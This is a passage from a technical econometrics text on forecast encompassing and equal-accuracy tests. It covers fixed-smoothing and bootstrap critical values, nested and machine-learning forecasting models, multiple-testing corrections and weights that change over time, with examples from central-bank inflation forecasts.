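instead of 1. With ν = 6 the variance is 2, and a one-sided 5% test rejects a true null 12% of the time however long the record is. S avoids this because it uses the variance of the products themselves. A regression with HAC standard errors also avoids it in large samples. Neither helps if ν is 4 or less, because the variance of the products is then infinite.

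A steady bias in either forecast also affects d. To remove this effect, the analyst subtracts the average from e1 and from the gap before multiplying them, which is equivalent to adding a constant to form (a). For form (b), the regression of the outcome on both forecasts, the analyst multiplies the residuals from the two-step calculation described earlier.

### Fixed-smoothing critical values

The methods described so far treat the estimated long-run variance almost as if it were the true one. In a short sample the estimate is noisy, and S is often large only because the estimate happens to be small. Fixed-smoothing methods include this noise in the distribution of S, which raises the critical values.

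Coroneo and Iacone (2020), in *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics*, describe two versions for the equal-accuracy test. The same steps work for encompassing, with d as defined above. The first version uses the periodogram, which measures how much of a series' movement comes from cycles of each length:

1. Choose the number of cycles, m, as the whole-number part of the cube root of T. For T = 40 the cube root is 3.42, so m = 3.
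2. For j = 1, 2 and 3, multiply the products d by a cosine wave and by a sine wave that each complete j cycles over the record. With 40 quarters, these cycles last 40, 20 and about 13 quarters.
3. For each j, add up the two sets of results over time, square both totals, add the squares and divide by T. This gives one periodogram ordinate, scaled to be an estimate of the long-run variance.
4. Average the three ordinates to get LRV, and calculate S without the small-sample correction.
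5. Compare S with the t distribution with 2m = 6 degrees of freedom.

The method uses slow cycles because slow movements in d do not cancel out when averaged over the record. The estimate is an average of squares, so it cannot be negative. Each ordinate contains two squared sums, one from the cosine and one from the sine, so three ordinates give six degrees of freedom. The 5% critical value is then 2.45 for a two-sided test and 1.94 for a one-sided test, compared with 1.96 and 1.64 under the normal distribution.

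The second version keeps the Bartlett estimator but uses critical values that depend on b = M/T. For a two-sided 5% test, the formula is

1.96 + 2.9694 b + 0.416 b² − 0.5324 b³

Coroneo and Iacone set M to the square root of T, rounded down. For T = 40, this gives M = 6, b = 0.15 and a critical value of 2.41.

In an online appendix, Coroneo and Iacone simulated equal-accuracy tests at the 5% level on 40 forecasts. The table shows how often each method rejected a true null when errors were correlated up to one, three and five lags.

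| Method | Critical values | 1 lag | 3 lags | 5 lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimator | Normal | 7.5% | 11.5% | 17.3% |
| Bartlett, M = 3 | Normal | 8.9% | 12.0% | 15.3% |
| Periodogram, m = 3 | Normal | 9.3% | 9.0% | 9.8% |
| Bartlett, M = 6 | Fixed-smoothing | 5.1% | 5.6% | 6.4% |
| Periodogram, m = 3 | Fixed-smoothing (t, 6 degrees of freedom) | 4.4% | 4.1% | 4.3% |

The two periodogram rows use the same statistic, so they differ only because of their critical values. With 120 forecasts the distortions are smaller, but the test using the original estimator and normal critical values still rejected 8.5% of true nulls when errors were correlated up to five lags.

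The choice of standard errors and critical values can change the conclusion on real data. Coroneo and Iacone tested whether the US Survey of Professional Forecasters predicted the three-month Treasury bill rate better than a no-change forecast. For the 40 one-quarter-ahead forecasts from 1997 to 2006, the statistic was 2.46 with the original estimator, which is significant at the 5% level using normal critical values. It was 2.34 with Bartlett weights and 1.93 with the periodogram, both below their fixed-smoothing critical values.

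The larger critical values also apply to the confidence interval for λ. In the running example with year-ahead overlap, λ is 0.38 with a standard error of 0.26. The 95% interval runs from −0.13 to 0.89 with the normal critical value and from −0.26 to 1.02 with 2.45. The second interval includes both 0 and 1, so we cannot conclude from this record that either forecast adds to the other.

### Strongly persistent products

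Fixed-smoothing methods work when autocorrelation dies out quickly relative to the length of the sample. Coroneo and Iacone (2025) studied cases where it dies out more slowly. In their simulations, one forecast uses a predictor and the other ignores it, like a constant 2% forecast. The difference between the two forecasts' squared errors is more persistent when the predictor moves more slowly.

The table shows their results for a two-sided 5% test of equal accuracy with 50 forecasts, using the periodogram and fixed-smoothing critical values. The predictor either has no persistence or keeps 90% of its value from one period to the next.

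| Ordinates m | Critical value | True null rejected, no persistence | False null rejected, no persistence | True null rejected, 90% persistence | False null rejected, 90% persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.30 | 5% | 36% | 11% | 7% |
| 2 | 2.78 | 5% | 61% | 16% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.45 | 5% | 73% | 19% | 12% |
| 7 | 2.14 | 5% | 85% | 27% | 22% |
| 13 | 2.06 | 6% | 88% | 35% | 31% |

With 90% persistence, the test rejected a false null less often than a true one, so a rejection is not evidence of a difference in accuracy. Using fewer ordinates reduces the false rejections but does not restore the test's ability to detect a difference.

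Coroneo and Iacone's euro-area results show that a test can fail to reject a poor benchmark. One quarter ahead, the model based on past inflation had a mean squared error of 0.135, compared with 1.418 for the constant 2% forecast. The difference was significant at the 5% level with three periodogram ordinates but not with one or two. They conclude that it may be harder for a good forecast to significantly outperform a bad benchmark with persistent errors than a benchmark nearly as good as itself.

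The analyst should check the series being averaged for a unit root, as Coroneo and Iacone recommend, and look at its autocorrelations. In their application, they discarded the results for six and twelve ordinates and treated those for three with caution. Automatic bandwidth rules would avoid only the worst distortions.

These simulations are of equal-accuracy tests, but the same warning applies to the encompassing statistic because it is also an average of a possibly persistent series. Adding the benchmark's latest known error to the regression, as in the lagged-error check, may help by removing the predictable part of e1. If the products are still strongly persistent, no critical value in this section makes the test reliable, and the analyst should report λ without saying whether it is significant.

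### The price in power

Guarding against persistence when there is none reduces the test's power. In the table's columns without persistence, all five choices reject about 5% of true nulls, but the test detects a real difference 88% of the time with thirteen ordinates, 73% with three and 36% with one.

For one-step-ahead forecasts with no autocorrelation, the periodogram test loses power without any benefit. Harvey and colleagues compared encompassing tests after adjusting each to reject exactly 10% of true nulls. With 32 forecasts, the corrected original test detected a useful forecast 69% of the time and the periodogram test 64%. The order reversed at longer horizons in very short records. With eight three-step-ahead forecasts and no autocorrelation, the periodogram test detected a useful forecast 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for the original test with a Bartlett fallback. They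 recommend the corrected original test for h = 1 and the periodogram test for longer horizons.

In the Bartlett version, a longer bandwidth also gives more accurate rejection rates but less power. The R package *ForeComp* calculates this trade-off for the Diebold–Mariano test by fitting a time-series model to the analyst's data, and reports how much the test's outcome depends on the bandwidth. An analyst without the package can run the test at two or three bandwidths and report all the results.

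### Bootstrap critical values

A bootstrap estimates the distribution of S by resampling the data. Coroneo and Iacone draw blocks of neighbouring observations, which preserve some of the autocorrelation. With T = 40, each block starts at a random quarter and has a random length of one to four quarters. A block that runs past the last quarter continues from the first. They join the blocks into a new series of 40 observations, subtract the original average d̄ from the new average, and divide the difference by a standard error estimated from the new series.

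After 10,000 repetitions, the 95th percentile of the absolute values is the critical value for a two-sided 5% test. A one-sided encompassing test uses the 95th percentile of the signed values.

In the simulations in Coroneo and Iacone's appendix, the bootstrap with Bartlett weights and M = 6 rejected about 4% of true nulls with 40 forecasts, and its power was close to that of fixed-smoothing tests. Coroneo and Iacone prefer fixed-smoothing because it needs far less computing. Strong persistence is also a problem for the bootstrap. Their 2025 paper cites simulations by Khalaf and Saunders in which the bootstrap was reliable only when the dependence was not too strong for the sample size.

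### The Bank of England's rules

In January 2026, Abiry and colleagues published the defaults in the Bank of England's forecast evaluation software. For the equal-accuracy test, the software uses the original variance estimator, switches to Bartlett weights only if the variance estimate is negative, and applies the small-sample correction. They cite Harvey and colleagues for this rule and say that the original estimator has better small-sample properties.

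The comparison with Bartlett weights leaves out the periodogram test, which Harvey and colleagues prefer for h above 1. They also simulated the Bank's rule. With 32 strongly autocorrelated forecasts at h = 6, the rule rejected 17% of true nulls in a two-sided 10% test of equal accuracy, compared with 11% for the periodogram test. The difference was much smaller for the one-sided encompassing test, at 13.6% against 12.5%. In the simulations matched to euro-area inflation, with horizons of up to twelve quarters and 21 to 29 forecasts, the rule's rejection rate reached about 24%. The Bank has 31 inflation outcomes at its longest horizon of twelve quarters, so its results there need the most caution.

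The Bank's regressions use a maximum lag of h, which matches the overlap as the Bank counts it, but if the software uses Bartlett weights, they would reduce the effect of the later lags. Year-ahead errors that each contain five quarters of surprises have correlations of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 at lags of one to four quarters. These correlations make the variance of the average error five times what it would be without correlation. The Bartlett estimate would make it only 3.4 times as large, so the standard error would be about 18% too small.

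For forecasts of the current quarter, a maximum lag of h = 0 assumes no autocorrelation, which can be badly wrong. In Coroneo and Iacone's comparison of current-quarter US unemployment forecasts from 2007 to 2016, the difference in squared errors had a correlation of 0.67 from one quarter to the next. The test statistic was 2.83 with the simple variance and 1.81 with Bartlett weights.

### Choices by horizon and sample size

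The choices below follow the recommendations in the two simulation studies, with h counted from the last known outcome. They assume that neither forecast comes from a model that contains the other, because such nesting can give S a non-normal distribution.

| Situation | Variance estimate | Distribution | 5% critical value, one-sided | 5% critical value, two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h = 1, no autocorrelation in d, T = 40 | Sample variance with small-sample correction | t, 39 degrees of freedom | 1.68 | 2.02 |
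| h = 2, T = 8 | Periodogram, m = 2 | t, 4 degrees of freedom | 2.13 | 2.78 |
| h of 3 or more, T = 8 | Periodogram, m = 1 | t, 2 degrees of freedom | 2.92 | 4.30 |
| h of 2 or more, T = 16 to 26 | Periodogram, m = 2 | t, 4 degrees of freedom | 2.13 | 2.78 |
| h of 2 or more, T = 27 to 63 | Periodogram, m = 3 | t, 6 degrees of freedom | 1.94 | 2.45 |
| Alternative for T = 40 | Bartlett, M = 6 | Fixed-smoothing, b = 0.15 | 1.98 | 2.41 |
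| h of 2 or more, T = 120 | Periodogram, m = 4 | t, 8 degrees of freedom | 1.86 | 2.31 |
| h = 1, but d autocorrelated | As for h of 2 or more | As for h of 2 or more | – | – |
| d strongly persistent, any h | None reliable | – | – | – |

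## Testing forecasts from estimated, nested or selected models

The critical values in the previous section treat both forecasts as given numbers, which suits an official projection. The Bank of England's staff may have used badly estimated coefficients to reach 4.42%, but that was the published forecast, and any mistake in the coefficients is part of e1. A backtested model is different because its coefficients depend on the analyst's sample. If one coefficient is too high, many forecasts in the record share the same mistake, which can change the result of the test.

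### When estimation error matters

Suppose the benchmark model predicts inflation as 2% plus b times an indicator x. An economist estimates b once, on R quarters of data, then makes T forecasts. The new forecast is a constant 2%. With the true b, the benchmark would encompass the constant. If the estimate of b is too high by chance, the benchmark overreacts to x in every quarter. The constant then gets a positive weight because it dampens the overreaction, as the noise forecast did in comparison A. The variance of d̄, the average of e1 (e1 − e2), is 1 + T/R times the value from the ordinary formula. With R = 80 and T = 40 the factor is 1.5, and a one-sided 5% test rejects a true null 9% of the time.

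West set out the theory in 1996, and Clark and McCracken survey it in *Advances in Forecast Evaluation* (2011). West's formula adds two terms to the long-run variance, one for the variance of the estimated coefficients and one for their covariance with the products in d̄. Both terms depend on how the forecaster re-estimates the model. The table applies the formula to the example above. A rolling window contains only the latest R quarters, while an expanding window contains all data up to the forecast origin.

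| Estimation of b | Variance of d̄ relative to a known b | True nulls rejected by a one-sided 5% test |
|---|---|---|
| Once, on the first 80 quarters | 1.50 | 9.0% |
| Every quarter, rolling window of 80 quarters | 0.92 | 4.3% |
| Every quarter, expanding window | 1.00 | 5.0% |

With an expanding window, the two extra terms cancel. A quarter in which inflation responds strongly to x lowers d̄, but it also raises later estimates of b, which makes later forecasts respond too strongly to x and raises d̄. Clark and McCracken report that West and McCracken found the same cancellation in 1998 for tests of bias and efficiency, provided the errors have constant variance and no autocorrelation. Year-ahead forecasts made every quarter have autocorrelated errors.

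Estimation error is also negligible if T is small relative to R, as Chong and Hendry first observed. It also drops out when comparing the mean squared errors of two non-nested models fitted by least squares, but the example shows that it does not generally drop out of encompassing tests.

Testing is easier against an official benchmark, because errors in the new model's coefficients then affect d only through the product of e1 and the model's predictors. If the benchmark is well scaled and its errors are unrelated to those predictors, this product averages zero and the ordinary test works. If the benchmark overreacts, the product may not average zero, which is another reason to correct the benchmark's scale first. This result does not hold when the new model contains the benchmark.

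### Why nested models break the test

Two models are nested if setting some of the larger model's coefficients to zero gives the smaller model. In a typical case, the benchmark predicts inflation from past inflation, and the new model adds an indicator such as capacity utilization, the share of factory capacity in use. The null hypothesis is that the indicator's true coefficient is zero.

Under this null, the two models are identical at the true coefficients. Their forecasts and errors are the same in every quarter, so d and its variance are zero, and the formula for the best weight λ gives 0/0. The usual normal distribution requires a positive long-run variance, a condition that *ForeComp* states for the Diebold–Mariano test and that West's theory also imposes.

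In practice the forecasts differ because the estimated coefficient is not zero. If the indicator and the unexplained part of inflation both have a variance of 1 and R = 80, the estimate has a standard error of 0.11, and the forecasts differ by the estimation error times the indicator. As the sample grows, d̄ and its standard error shrink to zero at the same rate, so their ratio S still has a limiting distribution, but usually not a normal one.

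Refitting the model can make S non-normal because each quarter's surprise then affects both that quarter's e1 and, through the coefficient, later gaps. If the coefficient never changed during the evaluation, the gap would be a fixed multiple of the indicator, unrelated to new surprises, and S would be normal.

Clark and McCracken (2005), in *Evaluating Direct Multi-Step Forecasts*, derived the resulting distribution for forecasts from a separate regression at each horizon. It depends on the ratio of T to R and on the number of extra predictors. Critical values are tabulated for one-step forecasts with constant error variance. At longer horizons the distribution also depends on unknown features of the data, so the analyst has to simulate it or use a bootstrap. If T is small relative to R, the distribution is again normal.

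In their simulations, a bootstrap worked reasonably well for all four tests. They applied the tests to forecasts of US core inflation from 1976 to 2004 and found that capacity utilization in manufacturing had significant predictive power.

### The Clark–West adjustment

Nesting affects the equal-accuracy test in another way. Estimating useless coefficients adds noise, so under the null the larger model has a higher expected mean squared error than the smaller one. The raw difference is therefore biased against the larger model. Clark and West proposed adding this noise back. For each quarter they calculate

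e1² − [e2² − (f1 − f2)²]

The squared gap between the forecasts measures the noise. The analyst averages this quantity over the record, divides by its standard error and rejects the null hypothesis if the ratio is above 1.64, the one-sided 5% value.

In the first inflation example, e1 = 0.6 and e2 = −0.3, so the forecasts differed by 0.9. The adjusted difference is 0.36 − 0.09 + 0.81 = 1.08, twice the product e1(e1 − e2) = 0.54 used in the encompassing test. It is always twice that product, because f2 − f1 = e1 − e2 and so e1² − e2² + (f2 − f1)² = 2e1(e1 − e2). Doubling every term leaves a t-ratio unchanged, so the Clark–West t-ratio equals the encompassing statistic without the small-sample correction.

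The test statistic is exactly normal in large samples only in special cases, such as when a no-change benchmark is compared with a model fitted on a rolling window. Otherwise, the normal critical value is an approximation. Doko Tchatoka and Haque, in *On bootstrapping tests of equal forecast accuracy for nested models*, describe it as conservative in large samples, meaning that the test rejects true nulls less often than the nominal 5%. In small samples with long horizons, Clark and McCracken report too many rejections.

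The danger of rejecting true nulls too often is greater for a test that divides the difference in mean squared errors by the larger model's mean squared error. Doko Tchatoka and Haque simulated this test at the 5% level with autocorrelated errors, one extra predictor and 50 observations, including those used for estimation. It rejected 10.6% of true nulls one step ahead and 27.6% four steps ahead. With 200 observations, the four-step rate was still 13.9%. They propose a bootstrap that resamples blocks of the larger model's residuals, which performed well in their simulations.

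### A different average

Pitarakis avoids the zero variance by changing how the test calculates an average. The null hypothesis says that the average of e1² equals the average of e1 e2. He keeps the ordinary average of e1², but splits the products e1 e2 into the first m quarters and the remaining T − m, averages each part, and takes the midpoint of the two averages:

average of e1² − ½ (average of e1 e2 in part 1 + average of e1 e2 in part 2)

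If m is close but not equal to T/2, the midpoint estimates the same quantity as the ordinary average but with slightly different weights. The two terms then no longer cancel exactly under the null, and the statistic has a normal distribution. The test works with expanding windows, long horizons and persistent predictors, and it uses all the data. *Robust Tests for Factor-Augmented Regressions* (2025) extends it to models that first condense many series into a few estimated factors.

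When the errors coincide under the null, with T = 40 and m = 18, the statistic equals 0.05 times the difference between the average squared error in the last 22 quarters and that in the first 18. If both forecasts became less accurate late in the record, as many did in 2021 and 2022, the statistic would be positive even if the extra predictors were useless. A doubling of the error variance would move it by 0.05, about one and a half standard errors. The analyst can check for this by repeating the test with m = 22, which reverses the sign of the distortion but not of a real gain.

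### Two null hypotheses

The null hypothesis in all these tests for nested models, called the population null, is that the extra predictors would not improve the forecast if the forecaster knew the true coefficients. A different null is that the extra predictors do not improve the forecast when the coefficients are estimated from the available data. The first null can be false while the second is true, because a predictor may matter but its coefficient may be estimated too imprecisely to improve the forecast.

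In the table, the benchmark has no estimated coefficients, the larger model uses 80 quarters, and the variance that neither model can explain is 1. The predictors are unrelated to each other and have equal variances. Each predictor adds roughly 1/80 to the larger model's mean squared error.

| Extra predictors | Variance they truly explain | MSE, benchmark | MSE, larger model | Best weight λ on the larger model | MSE, best combination |
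|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 1.01 | 0.76 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 1.13 | 0.24 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 0.125 | 1.13 | 1.13 | 0.50 | 1.06 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 1.30 | 1.13 | 0.71 | 1.09 |

The population null is false in every row except the first, and λ would be 1 in those rows if the coefficients were known. A false null doesn't guarantee that the larger model forecasts better. In the third row, the ten predictors matter, but replacing the benchmark with the larger model would raise the mean squared error from 1.04 to 1.13. The best combination of the two forecasts would lower it by only 1%.

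The running example shows how the tests can disagree for the same forecasts. If its two forecasts came from nested models, the average Clark–West difference would be 1.00 − 1.21 + 0.89 = 0.68. With independent errors, this is 2.1 standard errors above zero, enough to reject the population null even though the larger model was less accurate. The test suits an economist asking whether capacity utilization helps to determine inflation, but the rejection does not show that the larger model forecasts better.

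The second null suits a central bank choosing a forecasting tool, because the bank will have to use estimated coefficients. Giacomini and White developed the theory for testing it in 2006. Clark and McCracken explain that this approach keeps the estimation window at a fixed length while the number of forecasts grows. Because estimation error then does not disappear, the gap between nested forecasts does not shrink to zero, and ordinary critical values apply. The theory covers nested and non-nested models, Bayesian methods, and nonparametric methods, which do not assume a particular formula for the relationship.

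It excludes expanding windows, where the estimated coefficients would eventually settle at their true values. *Conditional Method Confidence Set* (2025), which extends the approach to choosing among many methods, has the same restriction. The theory also requires many forecasts relative to the window length, which is hard to achieve with quarterly data. In simulations that Clark and McCracken describe, one-sided tests of equal accuracy rejected true null hypotheses somewhat too rarely. Contrary to the theory, the rejection rate fell further below 5% as the number of forecasts grew relative to the window length.

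Which quantity the bank should test depends on how it would use the new forecast. If it would replace the benchmark, it needs to compare the accuracy of the forecasts as run. If it would keep the benchmark and give the new forecast some weight, it needs to estimate λ from those same forecasts and measure the reduction in mean squared error. The results in the table's third row would justify neither change if the larger model were expensive to run.

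### Models that someone tunes and refits

The theory for nested models covers linear regressions fitted by least squares, so it does not apply to most machine-learning methods. A random forest, for example, averages many decision trees and has no coefficient that turns it into the official projection when set to zero. The analyst can still calculate the encompassing statistic, but should treat the whole routine as the forecasting method, including the refitting, tuning and choice of predictors at each origin. Giacomini and White's argument covers the routine if it uses a rolling window of limited length. No equally general result exists for an expanding window, so rerunning the model with a capped window is a useful way to see whether λ changes much.

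Many methods can set the coefficients of all extra predictors to zero in some quarters. The new forecast may then equal the benchmark, making d zero. If the forecasts differ in only 15 of 40 quarters, the record contains about 15 quarters of evidence, and the analyst should report that number.

Studies often run several tests. *Electricity Market Predictability* (2025), for example, compares machine-learning models with least squares using the Clark–West test, the Giacomini–White test and a model confidence set, which keeps the models that the data cannot reject as the best. Agreement among them is reassuring, but they test different hypotheses. When the models are not nested, a Clark–West rejection means that the new forecast deserves some weight in a combination with the benchmark. The other two tests concern accuracy, so a useful but less accurate forecast could pass the Clark–West test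 and fail the others.

### When the benchmark is an input

A machine-learning model can also take the official forecast as one of its predictors and learn how to correct it. This makes the comparison nested even if the benchmark is a judgemental projection that no model produced. In the simplest version the new forecast is

f2 = f1 + b x

with an estimated b. If the correction is useless, b is zero, the errors coincide and the variance of d collapses again.

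Bianchi, Ludvigson and Ma (2022), in *Belief Distortions and Macroeconomic Fluctuations*, built such a model to measure systematic errors in US surveys. Their regression is

y = α + β f1 + B′Z + ε

where f1 is the survey forecast and Z contains about 70 other predictors, many of them factors that summarise hundreds of macroeconomic and financial series. The survey forecast is efficient if α = 0, β = 1 and every element of B is zero. They fit the regression with an elastic net, which penalises large coefficients and sets many of them to zero.

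Their procedure, which they repeat each quarter, has four steps:

1. Fit the regression on an estimation window of 24 to 60 quarters, using only data available before the survey's deadline.
2. Forecast a validation period of 12 to 28 later quarters, whose outcomes are already known.
3. Choose the penalties and window lengths that gave the smallest errors in the validation period, keeping the survey forecast if no alternative beat it there.
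4. Refit the regression with those choices and forecast the next four quarters.

The test period covers 94 quarters from 1995 to 2018. The model's mean squared error was 0.85 times that of the median forecast in the Survey of Professional Forecasters for inflation, and 0.88 times for GDP growth. The best weight on the model, calculated afterwards, was 0.68 for inflation and 0.83 for growth.

With the true coefficients, the best weight on the model's forecast would be 1, because the model already has the survey forecast among its inputs. Estimation noise lowers that weight, as in the table above. Together, the weights and error ratios imply that a combination would have cut the error ratio for inflation from 0.85 to about 0.81 and changed almost nothing for growth.

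Bianchi and colleagues chose not to run significance tests. They argue that a forecaster who wants the smallest squared error should choose the model with the smaller expected error, however noisy the comparison is. They also object that a test shows only whether there is a gain, not how large it is. This is reasonable for their purpose, but a central bank would also want to know how much of the gain might be luck.

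Based on a rough calculation from the published figures, the standard error of λ is about 0.24 for inflation and 0.38 for growth if the gap and the residual both have the autocorrelation of overlapping year-ahead forecasts. The weights are then 2.9 and 2.2 standard errors above zero. Both ratios exceed the one-sided fixed-smoothing critical value of 1.86 for a record of this length, but the growth ratio is below the two-sided value of 2.31. Neither weight is significantly below 1. The Giacomini–White argument gives some support for using these critical values because the estimation windows never exceed 60 quarters.

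When a model takes the benchmark forecast as an input, a λ near 1 does not mean the model could do without the benchmark. In the running example, the benchmark is f1 = c + p1, where c is shared information and p1 is private to the benchmark forecaster. A model that uses f1 and also has the private information p2 could forecast c + p1 + p2. Its λ would be 1 because the benchmark adds nothing to that forecast, but the model would lose p1 if the bank stopped making the benchmark forecast.

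Two further runs help separate the sources of the gain. The first omits the benchmark from the inputs, so λ measures what the other data add on their own. The second uses only the benchmark and a constant. If this smaller model does as well as the full one, the gain came from correcting the benchmark's scale or bias. Timing also matters, because a central bank has its own forecast before publication, whereas an outsider who waits for it may have newer data.

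### Picking the best of many models

Researchers usually try more than one model. With ten useless forecasts and independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false success is 40%. With 20, it is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%. If the standard error of λ is 0.16, as in the running example, the largest of the 20 estimates will average about 0.29 even though every true weight is zero. The number of forecasts tried should include every set of tuning choices the researcher compared on the evaluation outcomes, not just the models in the final table.

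The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% level by the number of tests. With 20 models, each has to pass at the 0.25% level, which raises the one-sided critical value from 1.64 to 2.81. The chance of detecting a true weight of 0.38 is then about 35%, compared with roughly 75% for a single test. The correction is stricter than necessary if the models resemble each other, because 20 similar forecasts offer fewer chances for a false success than 20 independent ones.

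A joint bootstrap accounts for the similarity between the forecasts. White's "reality check" from 2000 compares the best of many forecasts with the distribution of the best result under the null. An encompassing version, with standardised statistics as in Hansen's later refinement, applies the block bootstrap from the previous section to all the new forecasts together. Each resample uses the same quarters for every forecast, which preserves their correlation, and the analyst keeps only its largest statistic. The 95th percentile of these maxima is the critical value for the largest S among the actual forecasts.

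This version resamples only the forecast records, so it suits official projections and machine-learning forecasts that do not contain the benchmark, but not a set of models that all nest it. In simulations that Clark and McCracken review, White's method rejected the population null too rarely for such models and had less power than other tests.

For these cases, Clark and McCracken (2010), in *Reality Checks and Comparisons of Nested Predictive Models*, create artificial outcomes in which the null is true by adding random errors to the benchmark's fitted values. The errors have the same changing variance and overlap as the residuals of the largest model. They then refit every model on the artificial outcomes, record the largest test statistic, and repeat. In simulations with 17 and 128 models, false rejection rates were close to the nominal level in most settings, but modestly too high when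 predictors were very persistent and unexpected changes in them were closely correlated with those in the outcome.

The amount of computation is a serious obstacle for machine learning. Twenty models, 40 forecast origins and 1,000 artificial samples require 800,000 fits, not counting tuning. The proof also covers only linear regressions.

### Fixing the test in advance

A researcher can avoid a search over specifications, rather than correct for one, by writing down the model, target, horizon, regression form, alternative hypothesis and critical value before the outcomes arrive, and then running a single test. A 2026 study of the Federal Reserve's minutes, covered in a later section, used tests fixed in advance.

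The list should include the first quarter of the evaluation. Clark and McCracken cite simulations by Hansen and Timmermann and by Rossi and Inoue in which searching over start dates produced many false findings of predictive ability. Those searches covered many dates, and the effect of trying only two or three is less clear.

A plan written today cannot fully protect a test on past data, because the researcher already knows when inflation surged and which kinds of model coped. Only new outcomes remove that problem, and 40 quarterly outcomes take ten years to collect. Some researchers therefore select a model on the first part of a record and test it on the rest. In the running example, if one of 20 models has a true weight of 0.38 and the others are useless, selecting on the first 20 quarters finds the useful model a little less than half the time. A test on the remaining 20 quarters confirms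 it in about half of those cases, so the procedure succeeds roughly a quarter of the time. Testing all 20 models on the full record with the Bonferroni correction succeeds 35% of the time.

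## Weights that change over time and their use in live forecasts

An encompassing regression estimates one weight, λ, for the whole record, even if the new forecast helped in some years and was useless in others. The estimate is then an average that may not suit any of those years. Relative accuracy changes over time; for example, the Federal Reserve staff's lead over private forecasters has shrunk. A bank choosing a weight for next quarter therefore needs to know whether the old λ still applies.

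### Four quarters that decide the result

The invented record below has 36 calm quarters, which repeat one four-quarter pattern nine times, and a four-quarter surge. The gap is f2 − f1, and d is the benchmark's error times the gap.

| Quarters | Benchmark's error e1 | Gap | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, repeated nine times | 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 0.25, −0.25, −0.25, 0.25 |
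| Surge, once | 1, 3, 3, 1 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2, 6, 6, 2 |

In the calm quarters the products sum to zero, so λ is 0, with a standard error of 0.17. In the surge λ is 1. Over all 40 quarters the products sum to 16 and the squared gaps to 25, so λ is 16/25, or 0.64. Its ordinary standard error is 0.14, which gives a t-ratio of 4.6.

The full-sample λ is an average of the λs in the two periods, weighted by each period's sum of squared gaps between the forecasts. The surge covers a tenth of the quarters but accounts for 64% of that sum across the full sample. If the bank used a weight of 0.64 in calm quarters, its mean squared error there would rise from 0.25 to 0.35.

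The encompassing statistic S gives a weaker result than the t-ratio. It is 1.8 if the analyst treats the products as independent, and 1.2 after allowing for the correlation between neighbouring quarters. The four large products fall in consecutive quarters, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

Records that include 2021–2022 can easily look like this. The Bank of England's year-ahead inflation error for the last quarter of 2022 was 7.3 percentage points. Reporting λ with and without such quarters shows how much the estimate depends on one episode. Dropping them altogether is no solution, because a better forecast is most useful in a surge.

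Averaging can also hide a real effect. Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, tests whether the Federal Reserve staff's inflation forecasts two quarters ahead were free of predictable errors. The forecasts were too low in the 1970s and too high for about two decades after 1980, so the errors cancel over the full sample and the test does not reject that hypothesis (p = 0.81). When Rossi repeats the test in rolling windows, it clearly rejects.

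### Rolling windows

The fluctuation test, which Giacomini and Rossi (2010) introduced in *Forecast comparisons in unstable environments*, turns rolling windows into a formal comparison of two forecasts. With 40 quarters and a window of 12, it works as follows:

1. Average the difference between the two forecasts' squared errors over quarters 1 to 12, then 2 to 13, and so on up to 29 to 40.
2. Divide each of the 29 averages by a standard error based on the long-run variance of the whole record.
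3. Compare the largest result with a critical value that allows for the search over windows.

Using d instead of the difference in squared errors gives a rolling encompassing test. Giacomini and Rossi also proposed a one-time reversal test, which checks for a single date when one forecast overtakes the other in accuracy. This test suits a large, sudden switch, while the fluctuation test suits gradual changes.

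Rossi applies the fluctuation test to forecasts of the pound-dollar exchange rate. A model based on interest-rate differences has a mean squared error of 0.0249, compared with 0.0245 for a no-change forecast, and full-sample tests find no significant difference. The fluctuation test shows that the interest-rate model was better in the mid-1980s but not afterwards.

*Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time* (2024) explains that the test should have less power than a full-sample test if one forecast is better by a constant amount, and more if the difference exists only in part of the sample. Macroeconomic records are short for this purpose. In the running example, a 12-quarter window gives λ a standard error of 0.29 even with independent errors. A true λ of 0.38 is then only 1.3 standard errors above zero, and the analyst still has to raise the critical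 value to allow for 29 windows.

### Weights that depend on the state of the economy

A rolling window shows when the new forecast helped but not why. Odendahl, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2021), in *Evaluating Forecast Performance with State Dependence*, link performance to an observed variable S, such as GDP growth. Their encompassing version fits

d = μ + θ × G + u

where G is 1 if S is at or above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The null hypothesis is that μ and θ are both zero, so the benchmark encompasses the new forecast in both states. The analyst doesn't need to know the threshold. The procedure tries every value between the 15th and 85th percentiles of S, calculates a test statistic for each, and takes the largest or an average. It then simulates the critical value, because searching for the threshold makes large statistics more likely.

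In one of their examples, a predictor affects the outcome in only one state, but the new forecast uses it all the time. The best weight on the new forecast is 1 in that state and 0 in the other, and the full-sample λ equals the share of time spent in the useful state. The running example fits this pattern if the useful state occurs in 38% of quarters. In those quarters the benchmark's mean squared error is 1.55 and the new forecast's is 0.66, and in the others the two figures are swapped. A forecaster who could recognise the state in advance would have a root mean squared error of 0.81, compared with 0.93 for a constant weight of 0.38.

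Odendahl and colleagues applied the accuracy version of the test to US data. Forecasts of share returns based on the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates beat a simple average when GDP growth was low. Full-sample and fluctuation tests did not detect this. Job vacancies and new orders for durable goods improved forecasts of industrial production when financial conditions were tight.

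They used hundreds of monthly observations covering many separate episodes of slow growth or tight credit. Forty quarters ending in 2025 contain only one period of high inflation. If the new forecast did well in that period, the test cannot show whether it works whenever inflation is high or worked only in 2021–2023.

### UK price microdata

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata*, study a new forecast that they expected to help only occasionally. The forecast uses the individual prices behind the UK consumer price index, about 90,000 a month. In models where changing a price is costly for a firm, aggregate data are enough to forecast inflation after small shocks, but after large shocks the distribution of price changes across firms also matters.

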